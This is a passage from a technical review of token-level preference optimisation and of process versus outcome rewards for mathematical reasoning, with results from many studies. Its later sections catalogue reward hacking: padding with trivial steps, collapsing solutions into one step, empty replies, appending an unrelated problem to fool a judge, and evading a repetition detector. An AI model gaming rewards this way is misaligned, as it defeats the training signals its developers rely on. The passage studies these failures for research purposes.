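The results also depended on the training data. When GPT-4.1 could rewrite replies freely, the rate fell to 84.1% for DPO and 87.9% for TD-DPO, and the gap shrank from 5.5 points to 3.8. Training on a different dataset, where users suggest right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, gave accuracies of 70.8% with DPO and 73.5% with TD-DPO. Lai and colleagues attribute this smaller gap of 2.7 points to pairs that differ mainly in which option they name.

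### Weights from rewards, positions, confidence and gradients

TDPO, an early token-level variant from 2024, controls drift from the starting model separately at each token but still weights all tokens equally in the comparison. Later variants change which tokens count or what the loss compares.

TGDPO first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then uses that model's implicit token rewards to weight the tokens in a second run. If r is a token's reward under the first model, its weight is 1 + αr in the preferred response and 1 − αr in the rejected one. The weights are positive, so a rejected token with a positive reward is still penalized, but less. Zhu and colleagues tested four combinations of model and preference labels and found gains over DPO of 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates without the correction for length. DPO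 scored higher on one of the four MT-Bench comparisons, 46.3% to 45.0%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that methods such as TDPO still assume a preference between whole responses and only spread it over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, assumes a preference at every position instead. It compares the first token of the preferred response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on. In the simplest form, if d(t) is the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios and c(t) corrects for their different contexts, the loss is:

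loss = average over positions of −log σ(β × [d(t) − c(t)])

Each position now has its own σ, so a large gap at one token no longer weakens the update at the others. But the comparisons can be arbitrary. If one response begins "The tower opened" and the other "It opened", the loss compares "tower" with "opened", and every later token is misaligned by one position. Nguyen and colleagues reply that each comparison covers the text so far rather than an isolated token, and that c(t) keeps the method from attributing a difference between the openings to one token.

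With Llama 3 8B, TBPO averaged about 70.4% on six benchmarks, against 66.2% for DPO. On one of the six, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, TBPO scored 53.4% or 53.3%, depending on the version, against 48.5% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, TBPO's average was at most 1.7 points above DPO's. TBPO's answers to 200 test prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness were shorter than those of the other methods. Its loss stops at the end of the shorter response and divides by the number of positions. TBPO therefore changes the normalisation as well as the unit of feedback, and either change could affect length.

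Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, study a task where pairs differ very little. Their models extract records from text in JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names, and a right and a wrong output may differ only in one label. TAB-PO keeps the response-level DPO loss and adds a term for the preferred tokens that the model finds unlikely:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of −log P over preferred tokens with P below a threshold

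The table shows F1 scores for labeling passages of clinical communication. Both missed and spurious labels lower F1.

| Model and label type | Before | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad labels | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine labels | 74.5 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, broad labels | 73.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine labels | 66.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 74.0 |

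DPO made the smaller model worse, and DPO-Positive, the response-level remedy from 2024, recovered only part of the lost performance. TAB-PO's extra term applies likelihood training only to the tokens that need it most. Setting the threshold for selecting these tokens too high or too low reduced performance, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters, not just the added likelihood training.

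GAW-PO changes only the penalties in the rejected response. Before training, it calculates how the parameters would have to change to make each rejected token more likely. It compares that direction with the direction that would make the paired preferred response more likely, and with the average direction for all preferred responses. If s is the closer match of the two, a token's weight is:

weight = σ(−s / largest absolute s in the response)

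The weights range from 0.27, for tokens whose removal would most disturb the preferred behaviour, to 0.73, for tokens that conflict with it most. The method therefore penalises every rejected token less than DPO does.

On 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% and DPO 41.0%, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. A second experiment used the same learning rate for both and varied β, the strength of the tie to the starting model. DPO did best around β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability by β = 0.002. GAW-PO did best at β = 0.002, where it averaged 47.8%, nearly six points more than at β = 0.1. The two methods performed similarly at larger β, so GAW-PO's main benefit may be that it allows more aggressive training.

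### Do the weights find the right tokens?

Most of these methods have no token labels, so they take their weights from a proxy, and a poor proxy could add more noise than it removes. Lai and colleagues tested one such proxy, the model's confidence. ConfPO, a method from 2025, trains only on tokens that the model gives a below-average probability. In the sycophancy data, the tokens that differed between the two replies had a lower average probability than the shared ones (0.39 against 0.61). But ConfPO's selection matched the differing tokens with an F1 of only 0.63, against 0.59 for a random selection of the same size. The model often gave sycophantic words a high probability, so ConfPO skipped them. After training with ConfPO, 70.3% of the model's replies were non-sycophantic, far fewer than with ordinary DPO.

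*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy in a more targeted way. It builds preference pairs by generating one response from a full instruction and another from a version with some requirements removed. Each token's weight depends on how the entropy at its position changes between the two instructions, which is meant to pick out the tokens that the missing requirements affect. But the entropy at a position doesn't depend on which token the model wrote there, so a rejected token that meets the full instruction would get the same weight as one that breaks it. MuSC improved instruction following, but its main results combine the weights with the new preference pairs.

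Comparing the two responses directly is more reliable when they are nearly identical, but even then it marks too much text. Despite the instruction to edit as little as possible, the replies in Lai and colleagues' training pairs were only 37% similar on average by edit distance, so much of the text given double weight may be harmless rewording.

One reply to this objection is that the weights don't have to be very accurate. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, one clearly better than the other, and TGDPO performed about equally well with either. It scored 43.9% and 42.8% on AlpacaEval, and 34.3% with both on Arena-Hard. They take this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect similar scores if the second round of training helps regardless of which tokens get the larger weights.

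Dutulescu and colleagues have a better test. They trained the same model at β = 0.002 with three kinds of weight on the rejected tokens:

| Weights | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.8% | 75.4% |
| The same weight, 0.489, for every token | 45.7% | 62.4% |
| Random | 44.5% | 53.9% |

A uniform weight was enough to prevent most of DPO's collapse, even though it contains no information about individual tokens. This may be because, as in TD-DPO, a smaller penalty on the rejected response leaves a net upward push on text that both responses share. The gradient weights added another 2.1 points, so they seem to contain useful information. The sample weights also look sensible. In a chemistry answer, for example, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong.

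However, more than half of the 2.1 points come from HumanEval+, and that result is fragile. In another version, Dutulescu and colleagues divided the preferred responses into groups and used an average direction for each group instead of one for all of them. The HumanEval+ score stayed at about 75.6% with four or eight groups but fell to 63.0% with two, almost the same as with uniform weights.

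## Step-level against answer-level supervision of reasoning

Most mathematics problems have an answer that a program can check, so training on final answers takes little effort. Feedback on steps takes more work, but one reason to use it is that a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The problem asks how many face masks someone uses every two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice on each outing. The model correctly gets six masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and answers 12. Because 12 is right, rewarding the final answer also makes the false statement about days more likely.

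### What a step label means

Uesato and colleagues' annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. A positive label on a step therefore means that the solution is correct so far.

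In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. Annotators stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions end in a wrong answer because the researchers chose ones that their reward model at the time had wrongly rated highly.

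Sampling replaces the annotator with a model that finishes the solution several times from the end of each step and a program that checks the answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, generate eight completions per step. They either label a step correct if any of the eight reaches the right answer (hard labels) or score it by the share that do (soft labels). *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer completions because it finds the first error by binary search. If completions from the middle step succeed, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A 16-step solution therefore needs about four tests instead of 16.

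A third method uses a language model to judge each step. The labels are meant to mean the same thing as human labels, but they are only as reliable as the model's judgments.

Sampled labels measure something else, the chance of success from that point on, and the two can disagree:

| Step | Is it correct? | Does the right answer follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 2 days in a day", just before multiplying six by two | No | Probably |
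| A true remark that doesn't help | Yes | No more often than before |
| A sound first step in a problem that is too hard for the completing model | Yes | Rarely |
| A wrong total that the model may later notice and fix | No | Sometimes |

Hard labels, which count a step as correct if at least one sampled completion succeeds, exaggerate some of these disagreements. If the completing model recovers from an error 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%, so the false step counts as correct more often than not. If the model solves a hard problem from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 66%, and the sound step counts as an error.

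*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a step as correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it. Every step in a solution that reaches the right answer therefore counts as correct, even if the reasoning is faulty. Labels estimated by sampling continuations from a step have nearly the same limitation, because they depend only on the answers those continuations reach.

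Some newer methods try to keep both kinds of information. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models, BiRM and DuaShepherd each train one model with two outputs, one for the step's correctness and one for its chance of leading to the right answer. *StepWiser* (2025) still uses sampled completions but trains a judge that writes out its reasoning about a step before rating it.

### The first comparisons, 2021 to 2023

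Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, varied the unit of feedback without adding new judgements. They introduced GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution had the right final answer. One version made a single prediction at the end of the solution, and the other made one after every token. Both used the correctness of the final answer as the target.

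At test time, each verifier picked the solution it rated highest from 100 new ones. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but eventually chose better solutions, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting the result throughout a solution encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning, whereas predicting it only at the end lets the verifier memorise right answers. Both versions had labels containing the same information, so this is good evidence that the unit of feedback can affect learning by itself, though only for a model that selects answers.

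Uesato and colleagues also used GSM8K, with a 70-billion-parameter model, but measured both the share of wrong final answers and trace error, the share of right answers with at least one incorrect step. Human raters checked the steps of 200 right answers from each model. In the table, the low end of each range counts errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that at least one marked.

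| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
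| Imitation, then RL on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then RL on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

In the best-known result (the first two rows), final answers were about equally accurate, but faulty reasoning was much more common after training on answers alone. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process supervision because the model learns from complete worked solutions. But nobody scored individual steps in either run, so the gap is evidence for the value of good demonstrations more than for a smaller unit of feedback.

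Step labels themselves made little difference to trace error. With imitation learning, trace error was 4.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process reward model. After reinforcement learning the order reversed, with 3.4% for the outcome reward model and 3.8% for the process reward model. The ranges overlap almost completely.

The outcome and process reward models were very similar. The outcome model's predictions at each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, so a model trained to predict the answer learns to check steps. They add that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can contribute more to a highly rated result. The process model also started as a copy of an outcome model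 trained on 96 solutions per problem, and then learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more step labels. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, against 72.4% for an outcome model. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. The two models were trained on different solutions, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the labels.

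A smaller experiment does so much better. The large process reward model took the place of the human annotators, and small reward models learned from identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- the large model's judgement of each step, up to the first error
- the large model's judgement of the whole solution
- an automatic check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. They come from the same judge as the whole-solution judgements, and both indicate whether a solution contains an error, so the advantage of step labels comes from showing where the error is. Whole-solution judgements also gave better results than the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer check labels as correct. Part of the benefit credited to process supervision can therefore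 come from a stricter judge, even when the unit of feedback stays the same.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to the amount of data. In their experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better when both methods had plenty of data. But they graded every selected solution by its final answer, so the study doesn't measure how often the reasoning behind right answers was wrong. They also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions.

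### The same steps with different labels

Zhang and colleagues kept the unit of feedback fixed at the step and tested whether the source of the labels matters. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets and evaluated them on two tasks. In the first, the reward model chose the best of eight solutions, and the score was the share of correct answers across seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The F1 score on this task is high only if a model both finds errors and accepts correct solutions.

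| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench, GSM8K problems | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH problems | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

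The second and third rows use the same solutions and steps. Replacing sampled labels with a model's judgements raised the average ProcessBench score by 6.4 points and slightly lowered the share of right answers. Human labels gave by far the best error detection from the least data, but they cover different problems and solutions, so the advantage may not come from the labels alone.

Sampled labels worked best on the easy school problems and badly on the much harder problems in Omni-MATH, as expected when each label relies on only eight completions. On Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on the new sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the model judge's labels. The Math-Shepherd version accepted 95.0% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones.

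The best-of-eight scores do not show any of this, and none of the four reward models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often give their lowest score to the final-answer step. They conclude that these models have shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome. The sampled labels may encourage this shift, because nothing is left to complete after the last step, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right.

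One remedy is to keep only the solutions where sampling and the model judge agree on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting reward model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Other researchers still consider sampling worth improving because human labels are expensive. *SCAN* (2025), for example, tries to reduce the noise in sampling's labels and the computation it requires.

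### Choosing answers and training the policy

A policy trained on rewards from a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A milder form of this problem occurs when the reward model only selects among answers that another model has already written. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about 400 candidate solutions and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

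In the studies that Liu and colleagues compare, process reward models usually pick better solutions than outcome reward models. Math-Shepherd's step labels, which are derived only from final answers, improved selection among 256 solutions from three different models by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Liu and colleagues find the advantage much less clear in training, and suspect that step scores are noisier and easier to exploit, for example by padding a solution with correct but needless steps.

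*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case of training without step-level rewards. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for the final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required tags. Training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

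Both reasons also apply to learned outcome models, which DeepSeek rejected too. When it later used preference models for general tasks, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites two further reasons from DeepSeek's report that do concern the unit of feedback. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a small step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. R1-Zero shows that answer-level rewards can work very well with a reliable checker, but it isn't a controlled comparison with step rewards.

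Step rewards can fail to help even when a program checks the steps. The deductive puzzles in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* include systems of price equations, where a program can compare each intermediate value with the true one. The study tested rewards based on these comparisons, on a language model's judgements and on the policy's entropy. It also tested giving the answer's reward only to the answer's tokens, and mixing that reward with step rewards for the reasoning. None of these designs helped, but the study gives no scores for them, so we can't tell how close any came.

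Answer-level rewards did poorly on the price puzzles too. Half of the puzzles had no solution, and GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which scored 50%. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of sampled responses raised the scores to between 61% and 99%. As in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the models seem to have learned something from demonstrations that they could not learn from scores alone.

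*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using learned models to judge steps brings back the weaknesses that automatic answer checks had removed, and proposes writing programs to check each step instead. This approach suits tasks with formally defined steps, but a program could hardly have caught an error like "there are 2 days in a day" in free text.

### Recent successes

Recent methods that report gains tend to keep the reward from checking the final answer and use step scores to adjust it. PRPO and GRPO-VPS both do this and beat ordinary GRPO. PRPO gets its step scores from a process reward model, while GRPO-VPS scores each segment by how much it raises the probability of the known answer.

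Liu and colleagues describe several other designs:

- PROF uses step scores only to choose training examples. It keeps right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones.
- VPPO finds the first wrong step, rewards the steps before it and penalises only what follows.
- Posterior-GRPO, for programming, adds a reward for reasoning only if the code passes its tests.
- PAPO compares the quality of reasoning only among responses with right answers.

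PAPO's design can penalise the face-mask error even when the final answer is right. Suppose a group has three right answers and one wrong one, and one of the right answers contains the false statement. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58, including the faulty one. Now suppose a judge scores the reasoning in the three right answers as 1, 1 and 0. Normalising these scores in the same way gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If the two advantages are simply added, the sound solutions each get +1.28 and the faulty one gets −0.84, so training discourages it.

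This works only if the judge is reliable. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences, so the 0.01 gap in scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 would produce the same penalty as a much larger gap. Liu and colleagues report that the PAPO study also found that training on process scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse, while multiplying them by the outcome reward gave only small and inconsistent gains.

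### Faulty reasoning in newer models

Gains in final-answer accuracy don't show that faulty reasoning has become rarer. When Uesato and colleagues added reinforcement learning on final answers to their imitation-trained model, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2% while trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it shows that the two measures needn't move together. The main results for DeepSeek-R1, PRPO and GRPO-VPS are all final-answer accuracies, so they don't show whether faulty reasoning became rarer in those cases. FaithRL addresses faulty reasoning more directly. Liu and colleagues describe it as using step-level rewards for faithfulness to reduce made-up intermediate steps in question answering.

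Whether step feedback can reduce these errors depends first on what the labels measure. Labels that measure whether a step is correct can penalise the false statement about days, but those that measure the chance of success mostly can't. GRPO-VPS's segment scores are of the second kind, so the segment earns a reward if the false statement makes the model more confident of 12.

The judge also has to find the errors. On Omni-MATH, Zhang and colleagues' reward model trained on human labels located the first mistake in only 29.8% of faulty solutions. Stronger judges now exist. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 86.9% of responses to mathematics problems, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the models only had to judge each response as a whole, which is easier than finding a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

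Reasoning models are also harder to supervise step by step because they often correct themselves. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model learned to go back over its work. Uesato and colleagues' rule marks everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, including a successful correction. Lightman and colleagues' annotators would have stopped before reaching the correction. Training on either kind of label could discourage a model from correcting its mistakes, or give it no feedback on how to do so. A useful measure of faulty reasoning for these models would have to separate errors that the final answer still depends on from errors that the model has corrected.

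## How models exploit the counting of steps

A model that is scored on each step also controls how many steps it writes. It can spread one calculation over five lines, add obviously true remarks, or leave out the blank lines between steps so that the whole solution counts as one step. Whether any of this raises the model's reward depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into one value.

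Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a judge gives 1 to each of the eight correct steps and 0 to each of the two wrong ones. The model could add ten trivial correct steps, such as "Next, we look at the numbers", or merge everything into one long step, in which the judge might miss the two errors.

| Rule | Original | Ten trivial steps added | One step, errors missed | One step, errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
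| Sum | 8 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last step (correct here) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus 1 for each wrong step | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

If the reward is the sum of positive step scores, every added step raises it. If it is the mean, padding raises it by less and less (the next ten trivial steps would raise it only from 0.90 to 0.93), but adding a correct step never lowers it. If it is the minimum, padding never raises it and can lower it. For example, if the judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, a sound solution with 20 steps has a 67% chance of passing, compared with 98% for one with a single step.

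Liu and colleagues describe models that pad their responses with extra steps and others that write extremely few steps. Neither behavior improves the answers. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

### Paying for every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO, adding the step scores from a process reward model to a reward for the right answer. A right answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six steps scored at 0.9 earned 5.4 points, more than the right answer did.

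The model wrote more steps and made them shorter, until some were a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Even "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The response scored 146.42 in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

Two familiar remedies failed on solutions that the researchers had padded by hand. When step scores were averaged instead of summed, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough still scored higher than the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step also left some padded solutions ahead of the original, because a filler step still raises the total if its score exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, a filler step scored at 0.9 adds 0.4.

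Gao and colleagues then proposed two remedies of their own, Clip and Delta:

- Clip: reward = min(score − threshold, 0)
- Delta: reward = score of this step − score of the next step

Under Delta, the second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the final step gets only the answer reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH, where the model scored 24.9% before training.

| Added to the answer reward | Accuracy |
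|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| Step scores | 11.2% after the first pass through the data |
| Normalised step scores | 29.7% after the second pass, 12.4% after the fifth |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip removes the incentive to pad because it gives a step above the threshold zero reward and a step below it a negative reward. However, this makes writing no steps the safest choice, and only the answer reward gives the model a reason to write a solution.

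Delta limits the total reward. If the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they receive 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to the first step's 0.9 however many steps follow. The model still has a small incentive to pad, because training credits each step with its own reward and all later ones. Suppose the model is ready to write a right answer worth 5. If it first writes a filler step scored at 0.9, that step is credited with 5.9. The matching deduction of 0.9 falls on the previous step, which the model has already written, and the model then faces the same choice again.

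Potential-based shaping rewards each step by the new score minus the old one, so a filler step that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing. Adding Clip to Delta also ensures that a filler step earns at most zero.

The combined remedy mostly prevented harm. When six Qwen models always picked the most likely next token, it changed their accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the answer reward alone.

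### The minimum and the empty reply

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing:

credit of step t = lowest score in the response if t is at or before the worst step, otherwise 0

A real response from training illustrates the difference. Its first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six attempt to solve it but contain mistakes. In this example, a softened minimum also gives some credit to steps after the worst one.

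| Rule | Planning steps | Solving steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +2.54, +1.57, +0.82 | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 |
| Softened minimum | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.32, −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

The sum encourages planning and discourages trying to solve the problem. This leads to the first of the study's three failures, in which the model only plans. One sample response to a trigonometry problem recommends identities and rearrangements in seven headed steps but never calculates anything.

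With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, both runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, including one that also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The runs that used the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps.

PURE also only approximates the minimum during training, using an average that weights each score in proportion to exp(−score/0.1), so low scores dominate. If one step scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9, the result is 0.56, and adding forty more steps at 0.9 raises it to 0.69. Padding therefore helps slightly when the worst step is mediocre. If the worst step scores −0.5, even forty extra steps make practically no difference.

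In the second failure, the model put its whole solution in one step. The cause was the baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a response did better than expected. Cheng and colleagues first took the other responses' average reward per step and subtracted it once for every step. Responses with more segments therefore lost more reward, as with the normalised phrase rewards in Yin and colleagues' study, so a single step scored highest.

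The process reward model separated steps at blank lines, so the language model stopped writing blank lines. In one sample, it works through a triangle problem at length without any and gets √545 instead of 30. Switching to a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removed this incentive without changing the minimum, so the bias came from the normalisation.

In the third failure, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. This was the most common failure when process rewards were the only reward, and all such runs eventually failed this way. In the main run, it happened at training step 270. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if nothing follows it. When the response ends there, that high score is also the lowest step score.

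As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues checked final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether accuracy later collapsed.

| Model | Before training | Process rewards only | Answer checks only | Process rewards and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
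| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper gives 49.3% for the second model with only process rewards, but the five scores average 48.3%. The largest gain from adding answer checks, 5 points, comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Stable training is better evidence for the checks, which penalize empty replies. No rule for combining step scores can do this, because an empty reply has no bad steps.

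The checks did not stop every kind of filler. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, a few steps after the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses hardly helped, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed. The minimum neither rewards nor penalises this kind of repetition.

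### Averages, shares and verdicts

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using the same step judgements. Their judge is a 14-billion-parameter model. Without access to the true answer, it writes an assessment of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions to each problem.

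| Reward | How it works | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 for yes, 0 for no | 41.1% |
| Mixed step average | 0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | Advantage from the verdict, set to 0 for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | 0.8 × advantage from the verdict + 0.2 × advantage from the steps | 41.2% |

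The accuracies are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The model scored about 30% before reinforcement learning and 38% after training on checks against the true answers. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so two or three problems could account for selective advantage's lead over the verdict.

#### More steps

With the mixed step average, the number of steps rose throughout training. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a problem that asks for all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Converting the two numbers to ordinary notation took two steps in the first solution and nine in the second, including one in which the model only noted that 97 was "another number in base b".

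Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. If every step in both were correct, the longer one would score no higher, since 19/19 and 39/39 are both 1. Padding instead reduces the penalty for a mistake. The longer solution makes one when it includes 14 in a list it has restricted to divisors above 16. If the judge detects the mistake, it lowers the score by 0.4/39 = 0.010 points, compared with 0.4/19 = 0.021 in a solution of the original length. Even such small differences can matter, because GRPO enlarges them when it divides by the standard deviation.

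The number of steps also grew when Rahman and colleagues used selective advantage without a separate step penalty, even though selective advantage doesn't count steps. They explain that the judge performed poorly on long solutions and marked few steps as incorrect, so the selection had little effect.

The formula also favours trivial steps even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose half the solutions succeed and get an advantage of +1, and half fail and get −1. A harmless step that occurs equally often in both has an average advantage of zero under ordinary GRPO. Selective advantage keeps the +1 but changes the −1 to 0 because the step is correct, which raises the average to +0.5. Protecting correct steps in failed solutions therefore encourages filler as well as sound reasoning. The run with the exploit had no step penalty, so the 44.0% result may depend on having one.

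#### Fewer steps

The global step reward had the opposite effect. It gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Without a step penalty, the model soon put entire solutions inside a single pair of step tags. The judge still tried to divide the text into smaller steps, but it usually marked the first one correct, and the solution then earned 1/1 = 1.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to this division of the reward, since each of ten correct steps receives 0.1. But those ten rewards still add up to 1, and the first step gets credit for all of them. A single step has an advantage partly because normalisation subtracts the average step reward once per step, as in PURE's second failure. With an average of 0.1, the single step is left with 0.9, while the ten steps together are left with 0. A step penalty can offset this bias, but a baseline that doesn't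 depend on the number of steps would avoid it.

### Filler without counting

Rahman and colleagues also found a kind of filler unrelated to the number of steps. In runs that rewarded only the verdict and had no formatting rules, the model attempted the problem and then appended a different one that it could solve. In one sample, the model answers 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the right answer is 204, and then multiplies a matrix by −½ twice. The judge gave this response a full score.

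Accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 100 training steps with the two judges that marked steps in the response, but only after training step 400 with the judge that gave only a verdict. So even a response-level reward can produce filler if the judge doesn't check that the text answers the question. Requiring exactly one answer and no text after it closed this loophole, though it doesn't make the judge better at recognising irrelevant text.

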